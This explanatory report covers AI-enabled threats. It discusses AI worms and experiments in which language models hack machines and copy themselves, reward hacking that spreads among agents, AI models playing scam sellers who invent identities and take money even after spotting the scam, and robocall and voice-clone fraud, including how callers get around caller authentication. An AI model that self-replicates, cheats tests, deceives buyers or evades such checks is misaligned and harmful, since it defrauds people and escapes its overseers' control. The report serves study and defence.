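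An adaptive worm might also avoid the early collapse that Muchnik and colleagues observed. The few strains that escaped this collapse could infect typical computers, and a worm that tailors its attack to each target might do the same. This is a guess because the test network contained no well-protected machines.

The experiment also favoured the worm in other ways. Every machine had at least one weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and nobody was trying to stop the attack. Every machine could also reach every other one, whereas many organisations divide their networks into segments. Guan and colleagues expect that even basic segmentation would greatly limit the spread. The results show what the worm can do once it finds vulnerable machines, but reveal little about how well it would spread where such machines are rare.

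The AI worm was also slow, taking five days to reach about 17 machines because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. Conficker reached hundreds of thousands of addresses in a day. The AI worm left clear traces that monitoring software could detect, but the researchers had deliberately given it no means of hiding. They expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten the time defenders have to respond, though defenders can use similar models to find and patch weaknesses first.

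### Is a large model too big to spread?

A conventional worm is a small program, but an AI model can take up many gigabytes. Some security experts therefore doubt that self-copying models will spread far in practice. Their doubts mostly concern an experiment by Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, in which models had to break into another computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy.

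Earlier tests had measured parts of this process separately. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested five models on 201 tasks, covering skills such as obtaining computing resources and remaining active on a machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade, tested the whole process. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and the later Opus 4.6 in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0% and the later GPT-5.4 in 33%.

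These commercial models copied Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, rather than themselves. Qwen models could also copy themselves. A larger version succeeded 6 to 19% of the time, and a smaller one that ran on a single processor succeeded 33% of the time. Each successful copy could then attack another machine. According to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), shutting down one infected computer would therefore not be enough if working copies already existed elsewhere.

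The researchers had told the models to replicate and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable systems. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much weaker results in a company with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence thought the most powerful models could not feasibly spread this way because they need so much computing power. He was more worried about criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks.

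The model files in the Palisade experiment came to about 119 gigabytes. Sending that much data takes about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. The transfer would also stand out on a monitored network. File size therefore limits this kind of spread, but less so where nobody monitors the traffic.

The need for processors that can run an AI model limits where a worm can establish itself independently. Smaller models weaken this limit, and a worm doesn't need a copy of its model on every machine. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, only five of the 33 machines counted as having a suitable processor, and worm copies on the others relied on a model running elsewhere.

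Anthropic studied whether cheap household devices could take over this role. *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes the results. Fifteen cheap television boxes together ran a model of about 26 billion parameters, which none of them could have run alone. They produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a text of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. A worm that needs hundreds of answers for each target would be extremely slow on such hardware.

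In the same study, however, a model with only 9 billion parameters could set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. In a simulation, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, spread to all eight devices in four of five trials. Anthropic projected that small models might be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026, but acknowledged that no complete malicious program of this kind had yet appeared. Wang Liejun, a security expert at the Chinese company Qi An Xin, told the newspaper that AI worms currently had very limited ability to spread, though he took the long-term danger seriously.

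Anthropic also proposed using the size of the models to detect the worms. Internet providers could look for household devices that suddenly receive files of several gigabytes or start communicating with unfamiliar devices, then isolate those devices and warn their owners. In that case, the worms would spread less because someone was actively looking for them.

### Bad behaviour that spreads between AI agents

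Harmful behaviour can also spread between AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) without any of them breaking into a computer. Agents often read each other's messages and build on each other's work. Guan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a self-replicating message spread among AI email assistants. An agent may also pick up bad behaviour from another agent that isn't trying to influence it.

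*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed. Some agents instead broke their instructions by writing code designed only to pass the test, a kind of cheating that researchers call reward hacking.

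Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated. When they saw only honest work, 4% did. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds after a single planted agent began cheating. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

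Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but other agents could still read the rejected work, and 34% of those that saw it went on to cheat. In another, adding a note that an audit had overturned a cheat's acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. Agents that saw a rejected cheat still learned how to pass the test, so the record of past work acted as a reservoir for cheating.

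Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. Without a warning, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. In the large networks, where no work carried an acceptance label, cheating after three rounds was 12% with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

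The habit also depended on its setting. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Starting with new agents and a clean record can therefore end this kind of outbreak, but someone has to decide to do so.

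Some models were much more resistant than others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating would presumably spread less easily in a team that included such a model than in one made up of copies of a susceptible model. But resistance may depend on the task, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

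An outbreak can also start without an earlier cheater to copy. In teams that began with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this largely to one sentence in the agents' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with no earlier work to look at, 30 of the 68 who had read this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 who had not read it.

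## Fraud when each attempt costs almost nothing

Fraud may decline when it stops being profitable, much as fishing boats stay in port when the catch won't cover the cost of the trip. In 2008, two Microsoft researchers applied this reasoning to phishing, the use of fake emails and websites to steal passwords and money.

AI makes fraud attempts cheaper. This could raise losses, because more attempts become worthwhile, or lower them if too many criminals compete for the same money.

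### Phishing as an overfished commons

Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, start with a pool of money, X, that phishers could steal. It is smaller than the total in all online accounts, since some people are too wary to fall for phishing and some banks make transfers difficult. E is the combined effort of all phishers, measured for instance in hours, and H is the amount they steal each year. Left alone, the pool grows at a rate f(X) until it reaches some maximum. Thefts shrink it, so

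dX/dt = f(X) − m·H

The number m is at least 1, and it is higher if victims become more careful with the rest of their money, because each theft then puts more than the stolen sum out of criminals' reach. The pool stays the same size when m·H equals f(X), so phishers can keep stealing only as much as the pool regains.

Nobody can keep new phishers out of the pool. When phishing pays better than other work, more people take it up and the pool shrinks. People stop joining once the average return, H/E, falls to the cost of an hour's effort, which is mostly the income a phisher could have earned elsewhere. At that point, phishers' total effort costs them as much as they steal. A single gang that controlled the whole pool would phish less and make a profit, but independent phishers have no reason to hold back. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons.

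Herley and Florêncio concluded that the easier phishing becomes, the less phishers steal in total. Cheaper tools attract more effort, which further depletes the pool of money available to steal and reduces how much it recovers. A rise in phishing emails would then be a sign that phishing pays badly, just as trawlers stay at sea longer when fish are scarce. In 2008 they thought total losses were probably falling.

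Phishing can also continue when it doesn't pay. Stories of easy money attract newcomers, who take time to find out how little they will earn, and more experienced phishers may earn more by selling them tools. Unprofitable fraud may therefore last longer than the model predicts.

### What happens as costs fall

Whether cheaper phishing lowers losses depends on how depleted the pool of stealable money already is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the pool can reach $100 million and grows by 0.5·X·(1 − X/100) a year, where X is its current size in millions of dollars and m equals 1. Suppose also that the average attempt brings in an amount proportional to X, because attempts succeed more often when there is more to steal. Criminals then stop joining when X falls to a level proportional to the cost of an attempt.

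If attempts are expensive, entry might stop at an X of 80. The pool then grows by 0.5 × 80 × 0.2 = $8 million a year, and criminals steal the same amount. If cheaper attempts lower the stopping point to 50, they steal $12.5 million a year. If the cost falls to an eighth of the original, the stopping point is 10 and they steal $4.5 million a year. The number of attempts rises across the three cases in the ratio 2 : 5 : 9.

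Falling costs therefore raise losses at first, and lower them only after the pool has shrunk below half its maximum. Herley and Florêncio argued that phishing could not still be in the earlier stage, because newcomers will keep finding it profitable as long as more effort raises total takings. But newcomers care about the average return, which falls from the start. At an X of 80, more attempts would increase the total stolen, but the average attempt would earn less than it cost.

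They allowed an exception for cases where the effort needed to reach the maximum takings would cost more than it brought in, and assumed that phishing could not pay at all in those cases. In the example, reaching the maximum would cost $20 million and bring in $12.5 million, yet criminals still steal $8 million a year with less effort.

Herley and Florêncio also pointed to a survey in which 66% of people had received phishing emails, which suggested to them that few profitable targets remained. But people who only receive a phishing email still have their money, and someone who deletes one may fall for the next.

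Even when cheaper attempts eventually reduce losses, this can take years. Suppose the stopping point drops from 50 to 10 and attempts jump straight to their new level. Criminals steal $22.5 million a year at first, because the pool is still large. The amount they steal stays above the original $12.5 million a year for about four and a half years.

### When AI enlarges the pool

AI can also change how much money criminals can reach. A scam that adapts to each victim's language and circumstances may work on people who would have ignored a standard message, enlarging the pool. If criminals can invent new stories faster than people learn to recognise them, the pool also renews faster. The table extends the illustration to these two cases, in millions of dollars.

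| Pool left when entry stops | Relative number of attempts | Stolen per year | Stolen per year if the pool can reach 200 | Stolen per year if the pool renews twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 50 | 5 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 9 |

A larger pool triples the losses when attempts are expensive but makes little difference when they are very cheap. Faster renewal doubles the losses in every case.

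The growth formula has a more basic problem, because victims' money does not recover the way a fish stock does. A depleted stock of fish recovers slowly because few adults are left to reproduce, but wages and pensions arrive even if a criminal emptied the account last month. If the pool instead refills by 0.25·(100 − X) a year, it grows fastest when it is nearly empty. At the same three stopping points, criminals then steal $5 million, $12.5 million and $22.5 million a year. Losses now rise with each fall in cost, instead of eventually declining as they did under the growth formula.

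Real fraud probably falls between the two formulas. A victim can replace a lost $100 from the next pay cheque, but may never rebuild a lifetime's savings. Fraudsters who can make cheap attempts are therefore least likely to run out of money to steal when their thefts are small and frequent.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain how AI could make new targets profitable. They calculate the value of a cyberattack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of preparing it. Criminals have therefore preferred to attack software with millions of users and to make the same ransom demand of everyone. AI could make it worthwhile to attack programs with only a few thousand users, or to work out what each victim would pay most to protect.

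In a test on half a million emails from Enron, an American energy company, an AI model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool. It also discovered, without human help, that an executive was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Processing all the emails cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest AI models and $1.50 with the conventional tool. The AI search therefore pays only if the extra findings are worth more than the difference, which becomes more likely as AI prices fall.

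### Why scammers wrote unbelievable emails

In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. In an online collection of such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although the scam is so notorious that mentioning these places should put people off. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argued that putting people off helps the scammer.

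Sending the first email costs a scammer almost nothing, but dealing with each person who replies takes time. That time is wasted if someone writes back for two weeks and then becomes suspicious. An absurd story discourages such people from replying at all, so those who do reply are more likely to pay.

Suppose a successful scam earns G after expenses, a failed conversation costs C, and a share d of the people who might reply would eventually pay. Talking to all of them is profitable only if

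d > C / (G + C)

If a success is worth $2,000 and a failed conversation costs $20 in labour, the scammer profits only if more than one person in 101 pays. If an AI model holds the conversation for two cents, about one in 100,000 is enough. The scammer can then send a believable email and answer everyone who replies, including the hesitant people whom earlier, less believable emails deliberately drove away.

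Cheap labour also weakens a defence that Herley recommended, in which "scam-baiters" pretend to be interested in order to waste scammers' time. He showed that adding false targets could protect many real ones. In one of his examples, cutting the share of promising targets from 10% to 1% reduced the number of victims almost 24-fold. This happened because the scammer had to become much more selective, which there is little need to do when each conversation costs two cents.

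The explanation may be wrong about real scammers. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Inexperienced scammers may just copy a familiar story and earn very little from it. Labour costs matter either way, since a criminal with limited time has to choose whom to pursue.

Some costs remain even if conversation is free. Herley notes that criminals must recruit and manage "mules", people who move the stolen money, to empty bank accounts. Banks can raise this cost by delaying or blocking payments.

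### AI models that sell furniture they don't have

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether commercially available AI models would play the seller in a common online scam. The seller offers free patio furniture but asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, and the furniture never arrives. Squire told ten models to get the buyer to send money. The instructions did not use the word "scam" or any trick to get around the models' safeguards.

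The same model also played the buyer, who could be any of four characters. The credulous buyer needed only to know where to send the money. Another wanted a delivery date and stable terms, and a cautious one wanted some reassurance, such as paying half on delivery. The guarded buyer wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again. Each model played 30 conversations with each buyer, for a total of 1,200 across all models.

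The buyer paid in 737 conversations, or 61%, usually within three or four turns. The first three kinds of buyer paid in 87 to 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam, while the guarded buyer paid in 21%. Some sellers overcame the guarded buyer's doubts by inventing an identity. Kimi, a Chinese model, made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations and was paid in all of them.

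Running both sides of all the conversations cost about $18, or 2.5 cents per payment. If one buyer in about 2,300 paid a $35 deposit, that would cover the cost of the AI. The experiment left out the other costs of a real scam, such as keeping a marketplace account open and collecting the money.

Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, and a criminal needs only one that will. Grok refused all 120 of its conversations, and Meta's Muse stopped to warn the buyer in 55. Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which defeats the scam. In 133 conversations, the seller's reasoning identified a possible scam, but the seller took the money anyway.

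The success rate is weak evidence of how often people would pay, because Squire instructed the buyers to want the furniture and told them they were in a simulation. The same model also played both roles, which makes it hard to tell whether the seller was persuasive or the buyer was gullible. The experiment is stronger evidence of what an attempt costs and of the model's willingness to make one.

### Weeks of conversation without a human

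Scams that collect small delivery fees leave little money for labour, but some criminals spend weeks on each victim. In a romance-baiting scam, for example, a fraudster builds a friendship or romance and then persuades the victim to invest in a fake cryptocurrency scheme. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of these scams from guarded compounds, where they force trafficked people to work.

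For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them low-level workers and survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust. This work is mostly scripted text conversation, which the researchers think AI could take over. Senior staff handled the final stage, in which victims hand over their savings. Scam organisations already used AI widely, including for translation.

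Gressel and colleagues also compared an AI model with human operators in a week-long trial. They told 22 participants to expect conversations with two people, but one was the AI. Participants trusted the AI more on average, and 46% complied with its request, while 18% complied with the human operators' request. The team also ran romance-baiting conversations through commercial safety filters, which flagged none of them, probably because friendly messages look harmless on their own.

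The trial was small, and agreeing to a request in a study is different from giving a stranger one's savings. But the human operators did worse under the same conditions, so there is little reason to expect that replacing people with AI would make the trust-building stage less effective.

Herley's argument about labour also applies to the compounds. Workers ask early about a target's job, family and investments, and drop people who seem unlikely to pay much. If AI handled the conversations, the criminals could keep trying with poorer or less receptive people. They would also depend less on large buildings full of workers, which police can find and raid.

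### What the reported losses show

Reported fraud losses are rising quickly. If fraud had passed the point where cheaper attempts reduce losses, losses should be falling even as attempts rise. The FTC (2026), the main US consumer protection agency, received reports of about $16 billion in fraud losses in 2025, roughly 25% more than the year before. Imposter scams, in which the criminal pretends to be a bank, an official or someone else the victim trusts, accounted for $3.5 billion, nearly three times as much as in 2020. According to Quartz (2026), about four in five people who reported an imposter scam had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700.

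Losses from internet crime reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion (AARP, 2026). For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports 22,364 of these, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about 4% of the total. Even if none of these crimes would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the year's increase.

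The true share is probably higher, because victims can mention AI only if they notice it, and someone who believed a cloned voice or a well-written message may never find out how it was made. The FBI said the figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Nobody knows how much of the growth in fraud comes from AI.

Most victims never appear in the federal figures. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, found that only 13% of scams had come to the attention of the FTC or federal police. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites an earlier survey in which 75% said one reason for not reporting was that they did not expect it to help them get their money back. If victims become more willing to report, recorded losses can rise without any increase in fraud.

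Gallup estimated that 6% of adults, or about 15 million people, lost a total of $68 billion to scams in 2025. Other estimates differ widely. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) estimated that 33% of adults had experienced a scam in the previous year, with unrecovered losses of at least $42.7 billion. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that online scams and crimes caused $148.2 billion in losses in 2025, about seven times what people reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

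Herley and Florêncio gave good reasons to distrust such large totals. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, a single doubtful claim of $485,000 would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. They estimated American phishing losses at $61 million a year, a fiftieth of a widely quoted figure. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million internet users typed a password into a fake site each year, and that half of those people lost $200 each.

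Gallup's $68 billion total has a similar weakness. The median loss was $500 but the average was $5,578, so a few large losses make up most of the total. A sample of this size would contain only about 300 people who had lost money themselves. The estimate could therefore be far off, though underreporting makes it likely that the true total is well above the FTC's $16 billion.

In a poll described in Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026), 58% of American adults said they received suspected scams every day. Gallup's figure was 41%. Even if that 41% received only one attempt every day in 2025, there would be about 2,500 attempts for each person who lost money that year. Fraud that fails this often is profitable only if the average attempt costs very little.

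The figures show no sign that overfishing has begun to reduce losses. They don't rule out a later reduction, because losses can rise for some years before criminals deplete the pool. Phishing is also only one kind of fraud, so the rise in total losses does not show that Herley and Florêncio were wrong about phishing in 2008.

### Repeat victims and new ones

Fraud could still run out of targets if nobody lost money to it twice. Gallup found that 24% of adults had ever fallen for a scam, and 10% had done so more than once. If everyone had the same risk and one scam had no effect on the next, only about 3% of adults would be repeat victims. The actual figure is higher partly because older people have had more years in which to meet scammers. Some people are also easier to reach or deceive, and losing money does not reliably protect them from being scammed again.

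Losing money to a scam can even make someone a better target for another. In a recovery scam, criminals pose as lawyers or officials and offer to get a victim's money back for a fee. The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about such scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International (2026). Herley suggested in 2012 that people who fell for one scam might be more likely to fall for an offer to recover the money.

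Other victims become more careful. Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, reports that some people Gallup interviewed had become less willing to shop online or deal with unfamiliar businesses. Herley and Florêncio represented this effect with m, which they assumed was at least 1. Recovery scams have the opposite effect and could push m below 1.

Even if being scammed once made people completely immune, fraud would not end soon. About 190 million American adults have never fallen for a scam, and at the 2025 rate it would take almost 13 years for all of them to do so. Some would resist any scam, but new adults join the population every year. Gallup found no difference in victimisation rates between age groups, so people do not seem to become safer as they grow older. Older people also tend to have more to lose. Americans aged 60 and over told the FBI they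 had lost $7.7 billion, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties.

New stories can fool people who have learned to recognize older scams. Reports of government imposters rose by 40% in 2025, which the FTC attributes partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls. Someone who had learned to ignore fake tax demands might still pay a small, genuine-looking toll bill. AI makes such stories cheaper to write and to adapt to each recipient, so the number of susceptible people can recover faster than it would through births or fading memory alone.

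## Robocalls and cloned voices in the United States

A robocall is a phone call that plays a recorded or artificial voice, usually after software has dialled the number. Some are useful, such as a school's notice of a snow closure, but many others try to sell people things they never asked about or to steal from them. Americans have received about 50 to 55 billion robocalls a year for the past five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocalls drop month-over-month and year-over-year in January* (2026). The total stayed in this range while regulators and phone companies tried to stop the unwanted calls and AI made them easier to produce.

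### Why a call costs almost nothing

The price of a call used to limit telephone sales and fraud. Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024) recount in *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* that deregulation lowered that price in the 1990s and set off a boom in telemarketing. Most phone companies have since moved their calls onto internet technology. North America now has more than 1,000 of these companies, and a call often passes through several of them.

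Each phone company knows only which company handed it the call. The recipient's screen shows whatever number the caller's equipment sent, because the designers of the older telephone system assumed that only trusted companies would connect calls. Displaying a false number, or spoofing, can make an overseas call look local. It also hides the caller from investigators, who have to trace the call back one company at a time.

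Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robocalls* that unanswered calls cost the caller nothing. They add that coding assistants now let people with no technical training automate their calls, and that artificial speech and translation tools let them record messages in languages they don't speak.

Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to telephone fraud in 2025 and received about 29.6 billion unwanted robocalls that year, which works out to roughly 3.7 cents per call. A scam call probably earns more than this on average, since many victims never report their losses and many of the calls were ordinary telemarketing. Even so, phone scams are profitable only if each call costs very little.

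### How caller authentication works

Congress restricted automated calls in 1991, and in 2003 the government opened the Do Not Call Registry, which now lists about 259 million numbers. Honest telemarketers check the registry but scammers ignore it, so the TRACED Act, which became law in December 2019, concentrated on the telephone network. It raised penalties, required regulators to choose an industry group to coordinate the tracing of illegal calls, and led to rules requiring phone companies to authenticate caller ID. The largest companies had to comply by June 2021 and most others by the end of 2023.

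The authentication system has the unwieldy name STIR/SHAKEN. Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains the steps. When someone places a call, their phone company checks what it knows about the customer and the number. It then adds a digital signature to the call, with one of three grades:

- A, or full attestation, means that the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number.
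- B, or partial attestation, means that it knows the customer but has not confirmed their right to the number.
- C, or gateway attestation, means that it has verified neither, which is common for calls arriving from abroad.

The signature travels with the call. The recipient's phone company checks that it is genuine, and its software uses the grade to help decide whether to put the call through, label it "spam likely" or block it. An A-grade call has the best chance of getting through.

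The system checks only the call's routing information. It can show that a caller has the right to use a number, but not whether the caller is honest or the voice is artificial.

### How robocallers get around it

A call loses its signature if it crosses older equipment that is not internet-based anywhere on its route, and later companies cannot recover it. Smaller phone companies are more likely to have such equipment. TNS (2026), which analyses calls for the phone industry, found that 85% of traffic between the largest American companies was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. A robocaller can therefore hide among unsigned calls by using a small company.

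Many companies have not fully installed the system. Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025), in *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, examined 9,242 companies' filings with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services. By late September 2025, 44% of the companies had installed the system throughout their networks, down from 47% a year earlier. Another 18% had partly installed it, and 31% had not installed it at all.

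The drop may partly reflect more honest filings, because the FCC had introduced a $10,000 penalty for false ones in January 2025. The figures also count companies rather than calls, so AT&T, which handles a huge number of calls and has a partial installation, carries the same weight as a tiny company with no installation.

A robocaller can also pass the check legitimately. Someone who rents a number from a phone company has the right to use it, so the company can give their calls an A. If people block that number, the caller can rent another. One campaign in July 2026 used thousands of numbers to make more than 40 million calls offering personal loans. Some companies also give an A without good reason, a problem raised in five filings to the FCC, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

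Prasad and colleagues used a honeypot, a set of phone numbers that exist only to record incoming calls, to measure how well robocallers had adapted. In November 2021, about 60% of the unsolicited calls it received carried a signature. By May 2024 about 80% did, and during 2024 roughly half had an A.

By comparison, the Congressional Research Service reports that about 45% of all American call traffic had full attestation in early 2026. The two figures come from different years and networks, but they suggest that an unwanted call is about as likely to have full attestation as any other call. A "verified" mark is therefore poor evidence that a call is safe to answer.

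### Counting the calls

The most widely used estimates come from YouMail, a company that sells call blocking. It projects national totals from calls to its customers, and identifies each kind of call from customer feedback, calling patterns and recordings. YouMail publishes one figure for all robocalls and another for telemarketing and suspected scams, and some misleading claims have come from confusing the two.

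Robocalls of every kind totaled 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. The total hardly changed even though unwanted calls rose by about 15%, to 29.6 billion, because reminders, notifications and other robocalls fell by about 4 billion.

*Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) describes the 29.6 billion as calls and texts together, but the number matches YouMail's figures for unwanted calls alone. A table from the website ScamVerify (2026) contains a more serious error. It shows "unwanted calls" falling from 50.5 billion in 2021 to 28.1 billion in 2022, apparently because it switches from counting all robocalls to counting only unwanted ones. It also gives 58.5 billion unwanted calls for 2019, about twice the 2025 figure, but Murray and colleagues, also using YouMail's data, found slightly more unwanted calls in 2025 than in 2019.

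More recent figures are mixed. Americans received 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, the most in a year and over 15% more than in October 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). But the total for the twelve months to July was 48.7 billion, the lowest twelve-month total since September 2022. Americans received 2.13 billion unwanted calls in July, about 14% below the monthly average for 2025 and almost exactly the average for 2024.

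Because YouMail profits from concern about robocalls, independent counts are useful. FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) gives the number of complaints about unwanted calls, in millions, for years ending in September:

| Year | All complaints | Complaints about robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 | 3.43 |
| 2022 | 3.05 | 1.84 |
| 2023 | 2.12 | 1.16 |
| 2024 | 2.09 | 1.10 |
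| 2025 | 2.62 | 1.60 |

Robocall complaints fell by about two-thirds between 2021 and 2024, then rose by 46% in a year. The rise supports YouMail's finding that unwanted calls increased in 2025, but complaints are a crude measure. The FTC does not verify them, and people may complain less once they get used to the calls or decide that complaining achieves nothing.

The honeypot run by Prasad and colleagues records calls without relying on people to report them. It received over 10 million calls between April 2019 and May 2024, and the researchers estimate that the volume fell by 25 to 50%. They could not attribute the decline to any single cause. Robocallers may also drop numbers that never lead to a sale, in which case calls to a honeypot would fall faster than calls to the public.

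Together, these sources suggest that unwanted calls fell for some time after 2021, rose again by 2025, and then eased somewhat. None of them shows the collapse in ScamVerify's table or a steady fall towards zero.

### The shift to texts

Some of the decline in calls came from a switch to texts. Americans received an average of 7.3 billion automated texts a month in 2021 and 19.2 billion in December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, which used estimates from the blocking company Robokiller. The increase alone was more than twice the monthly number of all robocalls. CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* (2025) gives similar figures for texts but presents them as annual totals, which makes the problem look about one-twelfth as large.

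Nobody seems to have a reliable count of scam texts since 2024, when Robokiller changed owners and stopped updating its estimate. YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, told Murray and colleagues that texts were probably still increasing but that messages sent through services such as iMessage were too hard to track.

STIR/SHAKEN does not cover texts, and the FCC decided against requiring a similar system for them because the technology was not ready. Phone companies filter texts, but some criminals now bypass the companies with a portable device that imitates a mobile phone tower, makes nearby phones connect to it, and can send 100,000 texts an hour.

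Scammers can also move from texts to calls. Altwlkany and colleagues cite a report from the Philippines that scam texts declined in 2025 while scam calls rose by 78% in the third quarter. A fall in one kind of message is therefore weak evidence that fraud overall has fallen.

Scam calls still cost victims more on average than scam texts. The average loss among people who lost money to a scam call rose from $3,172 in the first half of 2024 to $3,690 in the first half of 2025. It was $3,973 in the first half of 2026, according to WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026). The average loss from scam texts fell from $1,920 to $1,452 between the first halves of 2024 and 2025.

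A few very large losses raise these averages. The median loss to a scam call in 2025 was $1,835, about half the average. Still, the average loss rose by a quarter in two years, so harm can rise even when the number of calls stays level.

### Cloned voices

A voice clone is artificial speech that imitates a particular person, often made from a short recording. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call. The man who made the recording said it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

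The calls displayed another person's number, but Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put them on the network, gave them an A rating. The authentication system therefore made the spoofed calls look more trustworthy. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo paid $1 million to settle its case. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges.

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 law, so most calls that use them need the recipient's consent. The ruling settled a legal doubt and made it easier to act against companies and campaigns that use cloned voices, but it does little to deter criminals who already ignore the rules on recorded calls. A bill in Congress would require callers to disclose that they are using AI to imitate a human, and would raise some fines. In October 2026, the FCC received a request to allow political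 calls with AI voices.

Listeners are poor at recognising cloned voices. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played real and artificial speech to 529 people, in English or Mandarin. The listeners identified 73% of the artificial clips, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested newer clones of specific people in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). About 80% of the time, participants thought a clone and a real recording came from the same person, and they recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

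A real call differs from these experiments. The participants knew that some voices might be fake, and nobody was telling them that their daughter was in jail. Telephone sound quality can also hide flaws in a clone. But a mother knows her daughter's voice much better than a participant knows a stranger's, and she can ask a question that only her daughter could answer.

Even people who are fairly good at recognising cloned voices would be poorly protected by listening alone, because genuine calls greatly outnumber fake ones. Suppose that one in 1,000 urgent calls that seem to come from relatives uses a clone, and that a listener judges 73% of both real and cloned voices correctly. In 100,000 calls, the listener would suspect 73 of the 100 clones, but also about 27,000 genuine callers. Hanging up and dialling the relative's usual number is a much better test.

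Nobody knows how many scam calls use cloned voices. YouMail identifies campaigns partly by matching recordings, which works best when thousands of people receive the same message. A voice cloned to deceive one family may be used only once. A honeypot, a set of phone numbers kept to attract scam calls, would miss it too, because the numbers don't belong to real people whose relatives a criminal could imitate. The FBI counts complaints that mention AI, but that total includes many other kinds of crime.

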